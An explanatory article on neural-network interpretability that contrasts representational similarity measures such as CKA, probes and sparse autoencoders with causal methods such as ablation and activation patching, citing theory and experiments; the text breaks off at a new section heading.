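# When representational similarity diverges from causal role in neural networks

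## What do representational similarity and causal role each measure?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts automatically. Because nobody chooses these numbers by hand, researchers have to examine the trained network's internals to learn how it arrives at its answers. They can measure its internal activity and report what it resembles or what information it carries, which supports claims about representation. They can also change that activity and record what happens to the output, which supports claims about causal role, meaning the difference a part of the network makes to later computation and output. Many studies measure representation and then draw conclusions about causal role, but the two kinds of result often disagree.

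### Layers, activations and readouts

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of functions:

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$$

Layer 1 turns the input into a list of numbers, layer 2 turns that list into another, and so on until the last layer produces the output. A layer's activation is the list it produces for one input, and each place in the list is a unit. A layer with 500 units gives every input a position in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of units. Researchers often prefer directions because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. Stacking a layer's activations for $n$ inputs gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. A layer's readout is the later weights that turn its activation into the output.

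In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of replacing what came before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the activation at any layer as the sum of the input's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier components. Information can therefore remain in the stream long after the last component that uses it has run.

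Representational similarity measures what an activation encodes or resembles, which can be determined from the matrix of activations alone. Causal role is what the rest of the network does with that activation, so it also depends on the readout.

Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which compares activations, from functional similarity, which compares the outputs of whole networks. They conclude that the two need not correlate, since networks with similar activations can produce different outputs, and networks with similar outputs can have quite different activations. However, if two networks give clearly different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Causal role is more specific than functional similarity because it concerns what would happen if one part of a network changed,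 and two networks can agree on every test input while depending on different parts.

### Tools that observe

The most common score for comparing two layers is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ be the activation matrix of one layer and $Y$ that of another, possibly in a different network. The two may have different numbers of units, but row $i$ must come from the same input in both. Centering means subtracting each column's average, so that every unit has mean zero over the inputs. Linear CKA is then

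$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is the product of one $Y$ unit's value and one $X$ unit's value, summed over all inputs, which equals the covariance of the two units up to a constant. The Frobenius norm ($\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$) is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. The denominator uses the covariances within each layer to keep the score between 0 and 1.

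CKA is probably more intuitive as a comparison of two tables. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ lists the dot product between every pair of inputs as one layer represents them, so it shows which inputs that layer places close together. $YY^{\top}$ does the same for the other layer. The numerator of the formula is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between them, and it is high when both layers arrange the same inputs in the same way. It gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, so a direction with little variance hardly changes the score, however much the readout relies on it.

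CKA stays the same when $X$ is replaced with $XQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of the units, because $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity and the table $XX^{\top}$ does not change. It also stays the same when every activation is multiplied by the same positive number $c$, because a factor of $c^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Other invertible linear changes can alter the score. If $A$ stretches some directions more than others, the table for $XA$ is $XAA^{\top}X^{\top}$, and the score generally changes because $AA^{\top}$ does not reduce to a constant. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) gives both parts of this proof.

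Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method than CKA, looks for the combinations of units in each layer that correlate best, regardless of how much variance they carry. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that plain CCA is invariant to any invertible linear change, but a popular variant that first discards low-variance directions is not always. Some papers mistakenly credit CKA with the same invariance.

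*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought CKA, a score that specialists in kernel methods had already defined, into neural network research as a way to compare layers. The paper's main argument was about the choice of invariance. Kornblith and colleagues wanted an index that could help determine whether networks of the same design learn similar representations from different random starting weights, whether layers of different designs correspond to each other, and how far the representation depends on the dataset.

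There is a good case for the wider invariance. If a layer's activations change from $X$ to $XA$ and the next layer's weights change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, the product is still $XW$, so the network behaves exactly as before. Raghu and colleagues had argued on these grounds that an index should not depend on $A$. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed. They proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, any index with this invariance gives the same score to all representations of full rank, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also pointed out that training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that networks trained from different starts develop similar high-variance directions, so scale carries information worth keeping. Both objections are good, but an index that keeps scale, such as CKA, can fall when the network's behaviour hasn't changed.

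Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with identical ten-layer designs and different random starting weights, then matched each layer in one network to the most similar layer in another. A sensible index should pick the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA-based indexes. For transformers, all the indexes did reasonably well and the gap was much smaller. CKA also revealed a problem in a network they had made eight times deeper than the original, where more than half of the layers looked very similar to the last one. To confirm that these layers added little, they trained a classifier on each layer and found that its accuracy leveled off less than halfway through the network. Like CKA, this check measures the layers without removing any to see whether the network needs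 them.

Nearly all researchers now use the linear version of centered kernel alignment, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), because it performed about as well as nonlinear versions in early experiments.

CKA is closely related to representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008. RSA also builds a table of similarities between every pair of inputs for each layer or brain area. The researcher then correlates the entries below the diagonal of one table with the matching entries of the other. The original version used ordinary correlation to fill in the tables and rank correlation to compare them. Researchers can use other measures, and their choice determines which changes to a representation leave the RSA score the same.

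A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of the input from a network's activations, such as the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a sentence. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}})$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable from that layer. For a yes-or-no property, $W_{\text{probe}}$ is a single direction, and the probe amounts to measuring how far the activation extends along it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016, uses a version for whole texts that averages this measurement over all the positions in the text.

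With a probe, the researcher has to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a separate model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions out of a large stock. Its encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up to give an approximation $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training minimises

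$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

so the SAE pays for inaccurate rewriting and for using too much total strength, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. A feature is one of the learned directions together with its strength on each input. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and try to give it a name, such as "French text" or "legal language".

Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly, for any structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour associated with it. An SAE's training doesn't guarantee the effect on behaviour, because the formula above rewards an accurate and economical description of $h$ and doesn't include the network's output.

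A layer's CKA with another layer, the accuracy of its probes and the features of its SAE would also stay the same if every later layer were deleted.

### Tools that intervene

An intervention needs the later layers, because its result is a change in what they produce. Barez and colleagues give a general form. Let $S$ be the part of the network under study, $\tilde{h}_S$ the value that replaces its activation, and $M$ some score computed from the output. The effect of the intervention on input $x$ is

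$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where the second term comes from running the network on the same input with the replacement in place and everything after it computed as usual. The formula leaves three things for the researcher to settle: the inputs, the replacement value and the score. A part of a network therefore has no single causal effect apart from these choices.

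Ablation removes a part by giving it a neutral value. Zero is the simplest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the part's average over a dataset slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most units. To ablate a direction $w$, a researcher subtracts the activation's component along it and leaves the rest alone:

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

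Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved Louvre value, and checks whether the model is now more likely to answer "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the model processes the landmark.

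Patching gives more control than ablation over which information changes. The Colosseum prompt carries several pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English and that it concerns a location, and an ablation can disturb any of them. The Louvre prompt differs only in the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model keeps track of the language.

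The direction of the patch also determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs: a clean run on a prompt that produces the behaviour, a corrupted run on an altered prompt that does not, and a patched run that puts one clean activation into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the patched part was sufficient to restore it. If putting a corrupted activation into the clean run breaks the behaviour, the part was necessary.

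Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give opposite results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, so A is sufficient. Corrupting A alone then has no effect because B is still intact, and an experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that A does nothing.

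Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing the activation. The researcher chooses a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, then computes $\tilde{h}=h+\alpha v$. A common way to find $v$ is to take the average activation on prompts where the model shows some behaviour and subtract the average on prompts where it does not. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction for refusal, which can push a chat model towards or away from declining a request. A steering result is evidence that the direction can influence the behaviour, but other directions may influence it too. Barez and colleagues warn against treating one successful direction as a model's entire representation of refusal.

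The remaining choice is the score $M$. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a raw number, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The obvious score is the probability of the correct answer. Another is the logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale this difference so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference in general because it cancels the effect of components that raise both logits equally.

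Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, covers the whole output. If $P$ is the distribution over next tokens in the intact network and $Q$ the distribution after an intervention, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that $P$ favours. Unlike the logit difference, it reflects every change in the output distribution, including changes unrelated to the task. For example, if a component raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" by the same amount and leaves all other tokens alone, ablating it doesn't change the logit difference between the two cities, but the KL divergence is above zero. Whether the component matters depends on whether the researcher cares about the choice between the two cities or about the whole next-token distribution.

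### From resemblance to role

Three inferences lead from the observational tools to conclusions about causal role.

*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studied transformers with several parallel residual streams and concluded that high similarity between representations does not make them interchangeable in function. People who use a similarity score to compare two models, or two layers of one model, often assume that similar representations do the same job. Barez and colleagues note that the case for different models converging on the same internal representations usually rests on such scores, and that recent studies have found those results fragile.

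Some researchers now use similarity scores to choose where to intervene. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to find the layers that change most when a language model receives a set of standing instructions. It then patches the five most changed layers with activations from a run without the instructions, does the same for the five least changed, and compares the effects on ten coding requests. A model passes if patching the most changed layers alters the output more than patching the least changed. Ten requests per model is a small sample, but the test could still show that a larger change in representation does not predict a larger effect on the output.

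Decoding a property from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe is a separately trained classifier, and it can pick up information that the later layers never use. It can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

Representational similarity can partly predict causal role. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a truth probe's direction from one layer of a language model, which flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The paper then ablated sets of 16 SAE features out of 16,384. Ablating the 16 most closely aligned with the probe direction flipped 6.8% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random features. Ablating 16 chosen for both alignment and influence on the output, as estimated from the model's gradients, flipped 12.1%.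 Selecting features by alignment alone therefore worked far better than chance, but produced only a little over half the effect of selecting on both criteria.

Two SAE features can point in nearly the same direction and still have different effects when removed. When two SAEs are trained on the same layer from different random starting weights, many features in one have a counterpart in the other with a similar decoder direction. This match is based only on the decoder directions, while the effect of removing a feature also depends on how strongly it activates on each input, which the encoder determines. Features with almost identical directions can be active on different inputs.

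## Why can representation and function come apart?

Two hidden units are enough to make a similarity score disagree with what a network does. Take four inputs and three patterns of signs across them:

$$a=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad b=(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad c=(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Each pattern averages to zero, and no two are correlated. Network A has two hidden units, with values $10a$ and $b$. Network B also has two, with values $10a$ and $c$. Both readouts give the $10a$ unit a weight of 0 and the other unit a weight of 1, so A outputs $b$ and B outputs $c$.

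The only units that correlate across the two networks are the two copies of $10a$. Their products sum to 400, so the numerator of linear CKA is $400^2$. Within each network the corresponding sums are 400 for the $10a$ unit and 4 for the other, which makes the denominator $400^2+4^2$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{160{,}000}{160{,}016}\approx 0.9999$$

The CKA score is almost perfect, but the outputs agree on only two of the four inputs, which is no better than guessing. The whole score comes from the $10a$ unit, which neither network uses. Ablating it leaves both outputs unchanged but lowers the CKA to 0, because $b$ and $c$ are uncorrelated.

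It is just as easy to get a low score for two networks that do the same thing. Multiply A's $10a$ unit by 0.01, its $b$ unit by 10 and its readout weight by 0.1. The units are now $0.1a$ and $10b$, and the output is $0.1\times 10b=b$, the same as before on every input. The CKA between A and this rescaled copy is

$$\frac{4^2+40^2}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{0.04^2+400^2}}\approx 0.01$$

Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that A works like B and unlike its own copy. *Contravariance Theory*, a 2026 paper on when networks align, proves more generally that two networks with the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

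This happens because CKA weights by variance, and the unused unit has 99% of the variance in network A. CCA, which Kornblith and colleagues liken to linear CKA without that weighting, does better here. Its average correlation is 1 between A and the rescaled copy, and 0.5 between A and B. But no score that depends on activations alone can always be right. A third network could have exactly A's hidden units but read out $a$ instead of $b$. It would match A perfectly on every similarity index, but their outputs would again agree on only half the inputs.

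*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA measure the average agreement between the best linear readouts from two layers across a distribution of possible tasks. This average can be high even when the layers disagree on the one readout the network uses. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that these measures were not designed to show that two systems share a mechanism.

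There seems to be no general threshold above which a similarity score becomes meaningful. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes adjusting synthetic data to raise its similarity to neural recordings. The data matched the recordings' highest-variance direction first, and it matched the lower-variance directions much later with CKA than with some other measures. High scores did not guarantee that the data encoded task-relevant information, and what counted as a good score varied with the measure and the dataset.

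### One function, many hidden layers

The rescaling trick is a special case of a freedom that all linear networks have. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

$$\hat{y}=W_2W_1x,\qquad h=W_1x$$

Here $h$ is the hidden activation and $W_2$ is the readout. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ does not change the function, because the two changes cancel. In the example above, $Q$ multiplied one unit by 0.01 and the other by 10. The hidden activation becomes $Qh$, and the similarity matrix (the table of dot products between the hidden activations for each pair of inputs) is guaranteed to stay the same only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

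The hidden layer can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, as A's does with $a$, provided the readout cancels it or gives it no weight. $Q$ does not cover this freedom. Braun and colleagues derived equations for all weight settings that minimize training error and identified four classes of them.

| Class of solution | What the weights minimise besides training error | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
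|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activations plus the size of the readout | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of $W_1$ plus the size of $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data |

"Size" here means the sum of squared entries. In the two minimum-norm classes, any two solutions to the same task differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, so their similarity matrices are identical. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific, and call a representation task-agnostic if its similarity matrix depends on which of the many possible weight settings the network has.

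To show how much the task-agnostic solutions can vary, they used a task in which a network places items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. This network's similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the hierarchy. In a minimum-representation-norm solution, items that are closer in the hierarchy do have more similar activations. The similarity matrix of a minimum-weight-norm solution reflects a mixture of the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

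Braun and colleagues showed how this affects representational similarity analysis (RSA) by letting networks drift at random within a class, changing their weights but not their outputs. Whenever a comparison included a least-squares network, the RSA correlation fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Comparisons among the minimum-norm networks gave constant scores, but a minimum-weight-norm network and a minimum-representation-norm network with the same function still did not match perfectly, because the two classes have different similarity matrices. A linear decoder fitted to a hidden layer at the start of the drift also soon stopped working, although the network's output had not changed.

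Since trained networks often do have representations that reflect their task, something must favour them. Braun and colleagues tested the obvious candidates. Good generalisation isn't enough: the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include task-agnostic ones. Robustness to noise in the inputs isn't enough either. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}$$

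This depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so $Q$ cancels and the hidden layer can still look like almost anything. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise and $P$ training examples, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}\right)$$

where $W_1X$ is the matrix of hidden activations. Noise in the readout weights does more damage when the activations are large, and noise in the first layer does more damage when the readout weights are large. Shrinking the activations means enlarging the readout, so there is a best balance. Irrelevant activity adds to the cost and brings no benefit. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions reach the lowest expected error, and their similarity matrix is unique.

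In the two-unit example, the sum in brackets (without the constant) is $404+1=405$ for network A. The lowest possible sum is 4, which a network reaches by dropping $a$, carrying $b/\sqrt{2}$ in its hidden layer and using a readout weight of $\sqrt{2}$. The network that computes $c$ with the lowest sum carries $c/\sqrt{2}$. CKA between two of these lowest-sum networks is now correct in both comparisons, at 1 if both compute $b$ and 0 if one computes $b$ and the other $c$.

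Nobody has a full description of the solutions of real, nonlinear networks, but some changes provably preserve the function. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also add units with no outgoing weight, or split a unit into two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. Braun and colleagues applied such changes to networks with 1,024 hidden units trained to recognise handwritten digits, and produced a task-agnostic similarity matrix without altering any output. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights, which fits the linear theory. Braun and colleagues also arranged the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing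 the predicted label of any training image.

The analysis so far covers which solutions exist but not which ones training finds. Common training methods favour small weights, either through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of gradient descent, and that pushes networks towards the task-specific classes. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that, for one family of deep linear networks, stochastic gradient descent gives two networks the same representation up to rotation in every pair of layers, even when the networks have different widths, depths and training data. Most of the solutions with the lowest loss don't have this property, so training selects an unusual kind. The proof also suggests at least six ways the result could fail. The elephant example shows that a similarity matrix doesn't logically establish function, but how far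 trained networks depart from the favourable case is an empirical question, which ablation tests can help answer.

### Variance and importance

In network A, the high-variance unit had no effect on the output. A subtler case arises when a network uses all the features in question but represents some with far more variance than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that ordinary training often produces this imbalance.

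The simplest experiment used a small network with 32 binary inputs and two yes-or-no outputs. The easy output copies one input. The hard output is yes when an odd number of four other inputs are on. The remaining inputs are noise. These two properties are statistically independent, and the trained network got both right on every held-out example. In the last hidden layer, both properties have the same role, since each supplies one output through a linear readout.

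The researchers then measured how much of the variance in that layer each property explains, by predicting the activations from the property's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explains over 50% and the hard one around 5%. A plot of the two highest-variance directions shows two neat clusters, which correspond entirely to the easy property, so the plot gives no sign that the network also computes the hard one. In the 2024 study, when the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still got the easy output perfectly right, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

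The hard property had a strong causal role despite its low variance. The researchers steered the network along the difference between its typical activations when a property was present and when it was absent. For each property, this could flip the network's answer on every test example, and its answers about the other property stayed the same unless the shift was extremely large. Flipping the answer took a smaller shift for the hard property than for the other one. A direction with little variance can therefore have a large effect per unit of change, just as the $10b$ unit in the rescaled network needed a smaller readout weight than the $b$ unit it replaced.

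The imbalance seems to have two main causes. Networks learn easy properties sooner, and whatever a network learns first tends to take up more variance. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap comes from the number of ways to compute a nonlinear property. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking "X or Y, but not both", or by checking "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. These methods produce different patterns of activation, and a regression on the final answer misses some of the intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when the hard property came first in training and the analysis allowed for every pattern over the four relevant inputs.

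Similar imbalances appeared in transformers and image networks, and between common and rare properties of equal difficulty, but they aren't universal. In one vision task, shape accounted for more variance than colour in networks with residual connections, although colour was easier to learn. Some networks trained with dropout (which randomly switches off units) and the Adam optimiser ended up slightly biased towards the hard property.

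The same imbalance affects comparisons between models. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks that compute both an easy and a hard property with networks that compute only one of them. The two-property networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. The hard-only networks did not look particularly similar to each other, although they had learned the same task. With several tasks at once, networks trained on hard tasks could look less like others trained on those same tasks than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. This is arguably worse than a noisy score, because the ranking is consistently wrong. Changing the distance measure from Euclidean to cosine made little difference.

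Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that these comparisons are worthless. The two-property and easy-only networks look alike because they share a computation, but the score leaves out the computation that differs between them. Interventions only partly fix this. Researchers usually choose their targets with the same variance-sensitive tools, so they may confirm that the easy direction has a causal role and never test the hard one. Ignoring variance wouldn't work, because most directions in a layer like this have no effect on the output.

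### Computing on encrypted values

Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, where the usual tools could fail completely. It is a method for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a program has to add two numbers and multiply the result by a third. Someone encrypts the three numbers, and the program carries out corresponding operations on the encrypted versions. Each step produces a new encrypted value, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get exactly what the ordinary program would have had at that step. The method works for any calculation made up of additions and multiplications.

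When a program computes on encrypted data, every intermediate value is present and the later steps depend on it, but the encryption is designed to stop anyone without the key from reading it. A linear probe without the key should find nothing, and similarities between the encrypted values would give no useful information about the underlying numbers. Patching would still work in principle. A researcher could run the program on other inputs under the same key and copy one encrypted intermediate value into the original run. The later steps would process it normally and the decrypted answer would change, showing that the value matters even though the researcher can't read it.

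Trained networks are very unlikely to use anything like homomorphic encryption, which is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push learning systems towards simpler formats. But the example still shows that a computation can depend on a value that no simple decoder can recover, so a failed probe cannot prove that the value is absent.

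### Does similar representation guarantee similar function?

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, which seems to contradict the example of networks A and B. It defines both kinds of similarity in terms of information. Let $X$ be the input, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ two representations of it, and $Y$ a task, meaning a property to predict. The representations are similar if neither adds any information about $X$ to what the other provides. They are functionally similar for task $Y$ if the same holds with $Y$ in place of $X$. If $Y$ is a function of the input, then information about $Y$ is part of the information about $X$, so two representations that provide the same information about $X$ must also provide the same information about $Y$. Functional similarity does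 not imply representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about the task and discard different irrelevant details.

Networks A and B satisfy these definitions perfectly. The pattern $c$ is positive exactly when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, so either hidden layer is enough to identify which of the four inputs the network received. A and B are therefore functionally similar for every possible task, even though their outputs agree no more often than chance. Both can be true because "functional" here refers to what an ideal predictor could extract from each layer, and Almudévar and Ortega state explicitly that the networks' own outputs need not match. Their theorem is about what can be decoded from a layer, not what the network uses.

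Ideal predictors can undo any scrambling, so the paper also has a version that limits them to a chosen family, such as linear maps. (Causal methods face a related problem when their alignment maps, which match network states to an algorithm's variables, are too flexible.) The similarity score is the share of one layer's variance that the best map in the family can reconstruct from the other layer, taking the worse of the two directions. The functional test is stitching, which translates one network's activations with a map from the family, feeds them into the other network's readout, and measures how much accuracy remains. This comes closer to causal role because it uses a readout that a network really has. But it tests a trained translation of the whole layer, so it doesn't show which parts of the layer that readout depends on.

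The theorem for limited families assumes that each input always produces the same activation, that combining two maps in the family gives another map in the family, and that the layers reconstruct each other exactly. Near-perfect reconstruction is not enough. For example, a linear map from A's hidden layer to B's recovers $10a$ completely and $c$ not at all, and scores $100/101$, or about 0.99. But no linear translation of A's layer lets B's readout get more than three of the four inputs right.

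Practical results look better than this worst case. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The probability that stitching kept more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1 as the reconstruction score did. Many pairs with low scores also stitched well, as the theory allows. The study did not include transformers or language models.

### Does similar output guarantee similar representation?

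The opposite inference goes from what networks output to what their activations look like. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that assign probabilities to labels, a family that includes image classifiers and language models. Let $f(x)$ be the last activation before the output and $g(y)$ the readout vector for label $y$. Then

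$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}$$

Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs and labels, their last activations differ only by an invertible linear map, $f(x)=Af'(x)$. The readout vectors change to compensate, up to a shift that affects all labels equally. Because $A$ can stretch some directions more than others, the two models can still have low CKA.

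This result holds only under a condition called diversity, which requires the activations and the differences between readout vectors to each span the whole space. Network A fails this condition because its readout gives the $10a$ unit no weight. Diversity also requires more labels than dimensions. Language models easily meet this requirement, since a model like GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

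"Function" here means the model's own output distribution, produced by its own readout, which differs from how Almudévar and Ortega use the term. When two models have identical outputs and the diversity condition holds, the result also applies to interventions on the last layer. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $f'(x)$ in one model has the same effect on the output as adding $A\delta$ to $f(x)$ in the other, because the compensating readouts cancel $A$. Corresponding directions at this one layer therefore have the same causal role.

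Separately trained models never have exactly identical outputs, and the guarantee can fail when outputs are only nearly identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their activations remain far from any linear relation. For example, suppose a model's activations for each label form a cluster, and the readout vector for that label points towards it. A second model has the same clusters in each other's places, with the readout vectors moved to match. Both models pick the same label for every input, but each cluster has different neighbours. Lengthening the readout vectors in both models pushes the probabilities of all other labels towards zero, which also shrinks the KL divergence towards zero. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation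 between the models' activations never rose above 0.001.

There is some evidence that trained networks can perform similarly but represent the data differently. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice and got almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. In one model the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in the other it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The average canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical. Their last layer also had only two dimensions, which limits how many clusters can be neighbours in a way that a wide layer might not. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

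The follow-up paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proves that a different measure of closeness gives a real guarantee. The logit distance is the root mean squared difference between two models' logits. It gives full weight to unlikely labels, which hardly affect the KL divergence. If the logit distance is small enough, the last activations must be close to a linear map of each other. A small KL divergence also implies a small logit distance, as long as no label's probability ever falls below some minimum $\tau$:

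$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

This is little help in practice. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most $1/50{,}000$, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

The difference matters when developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", because they usually do this by minimising KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues tried this with a teacher trained to classify birds and to represent attributes such as crest colour. A linear probe on the teacher's last layer identified the attribute with 92% accuracy. Students trained on KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than the teacher did (93% against 91%), but a probe on their last layer identified the attribute only 6% of the time, against 3% for guessing. Students trained to match the logits classified birds almost as accurately, and probes identified the attribute 72%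 to 75% of the time. The students trained on KL divergence therefore imitated the teacher's answers well without preserving the attribute information in its activations. The experiment used small models, and no one has yet shown the same effect in the distillation of large language models.

These theorems cover only the last layer, while most interpretability research concerns earlier ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any layer. It shows that if training on unlimited data always leads to the same outputs, then the activations at an earlier layer are also the same up to a rotation or reflection, a shift and some error. The size of the error depends on how much the later layers stretch or squash distances, and it is zero if they preserve distances exactly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge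 that this condition is hard to test, although several common training techniques push networks towards it. Network A is about as far from meeting it as possible, because two inputs that differ only in $a$ are 20 apart in the hidden layer but produce the same output.

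## Do layer-similarity scores predict what ablation does?

Constructed examples can make any similarity score fail, but they don't show how often the scores fail on networks trained for ordinary purposes. The direct way to find out is to compute a score, remove part of the network and check whether the score predicted the damage. Few studies have done this. Most compare the score with something easier to measure, such as a probe's accuracy or the network's accuracy on unusual inputs, and the scores agree with some of these measures much better than with others.

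### Scores against probes and accuracy

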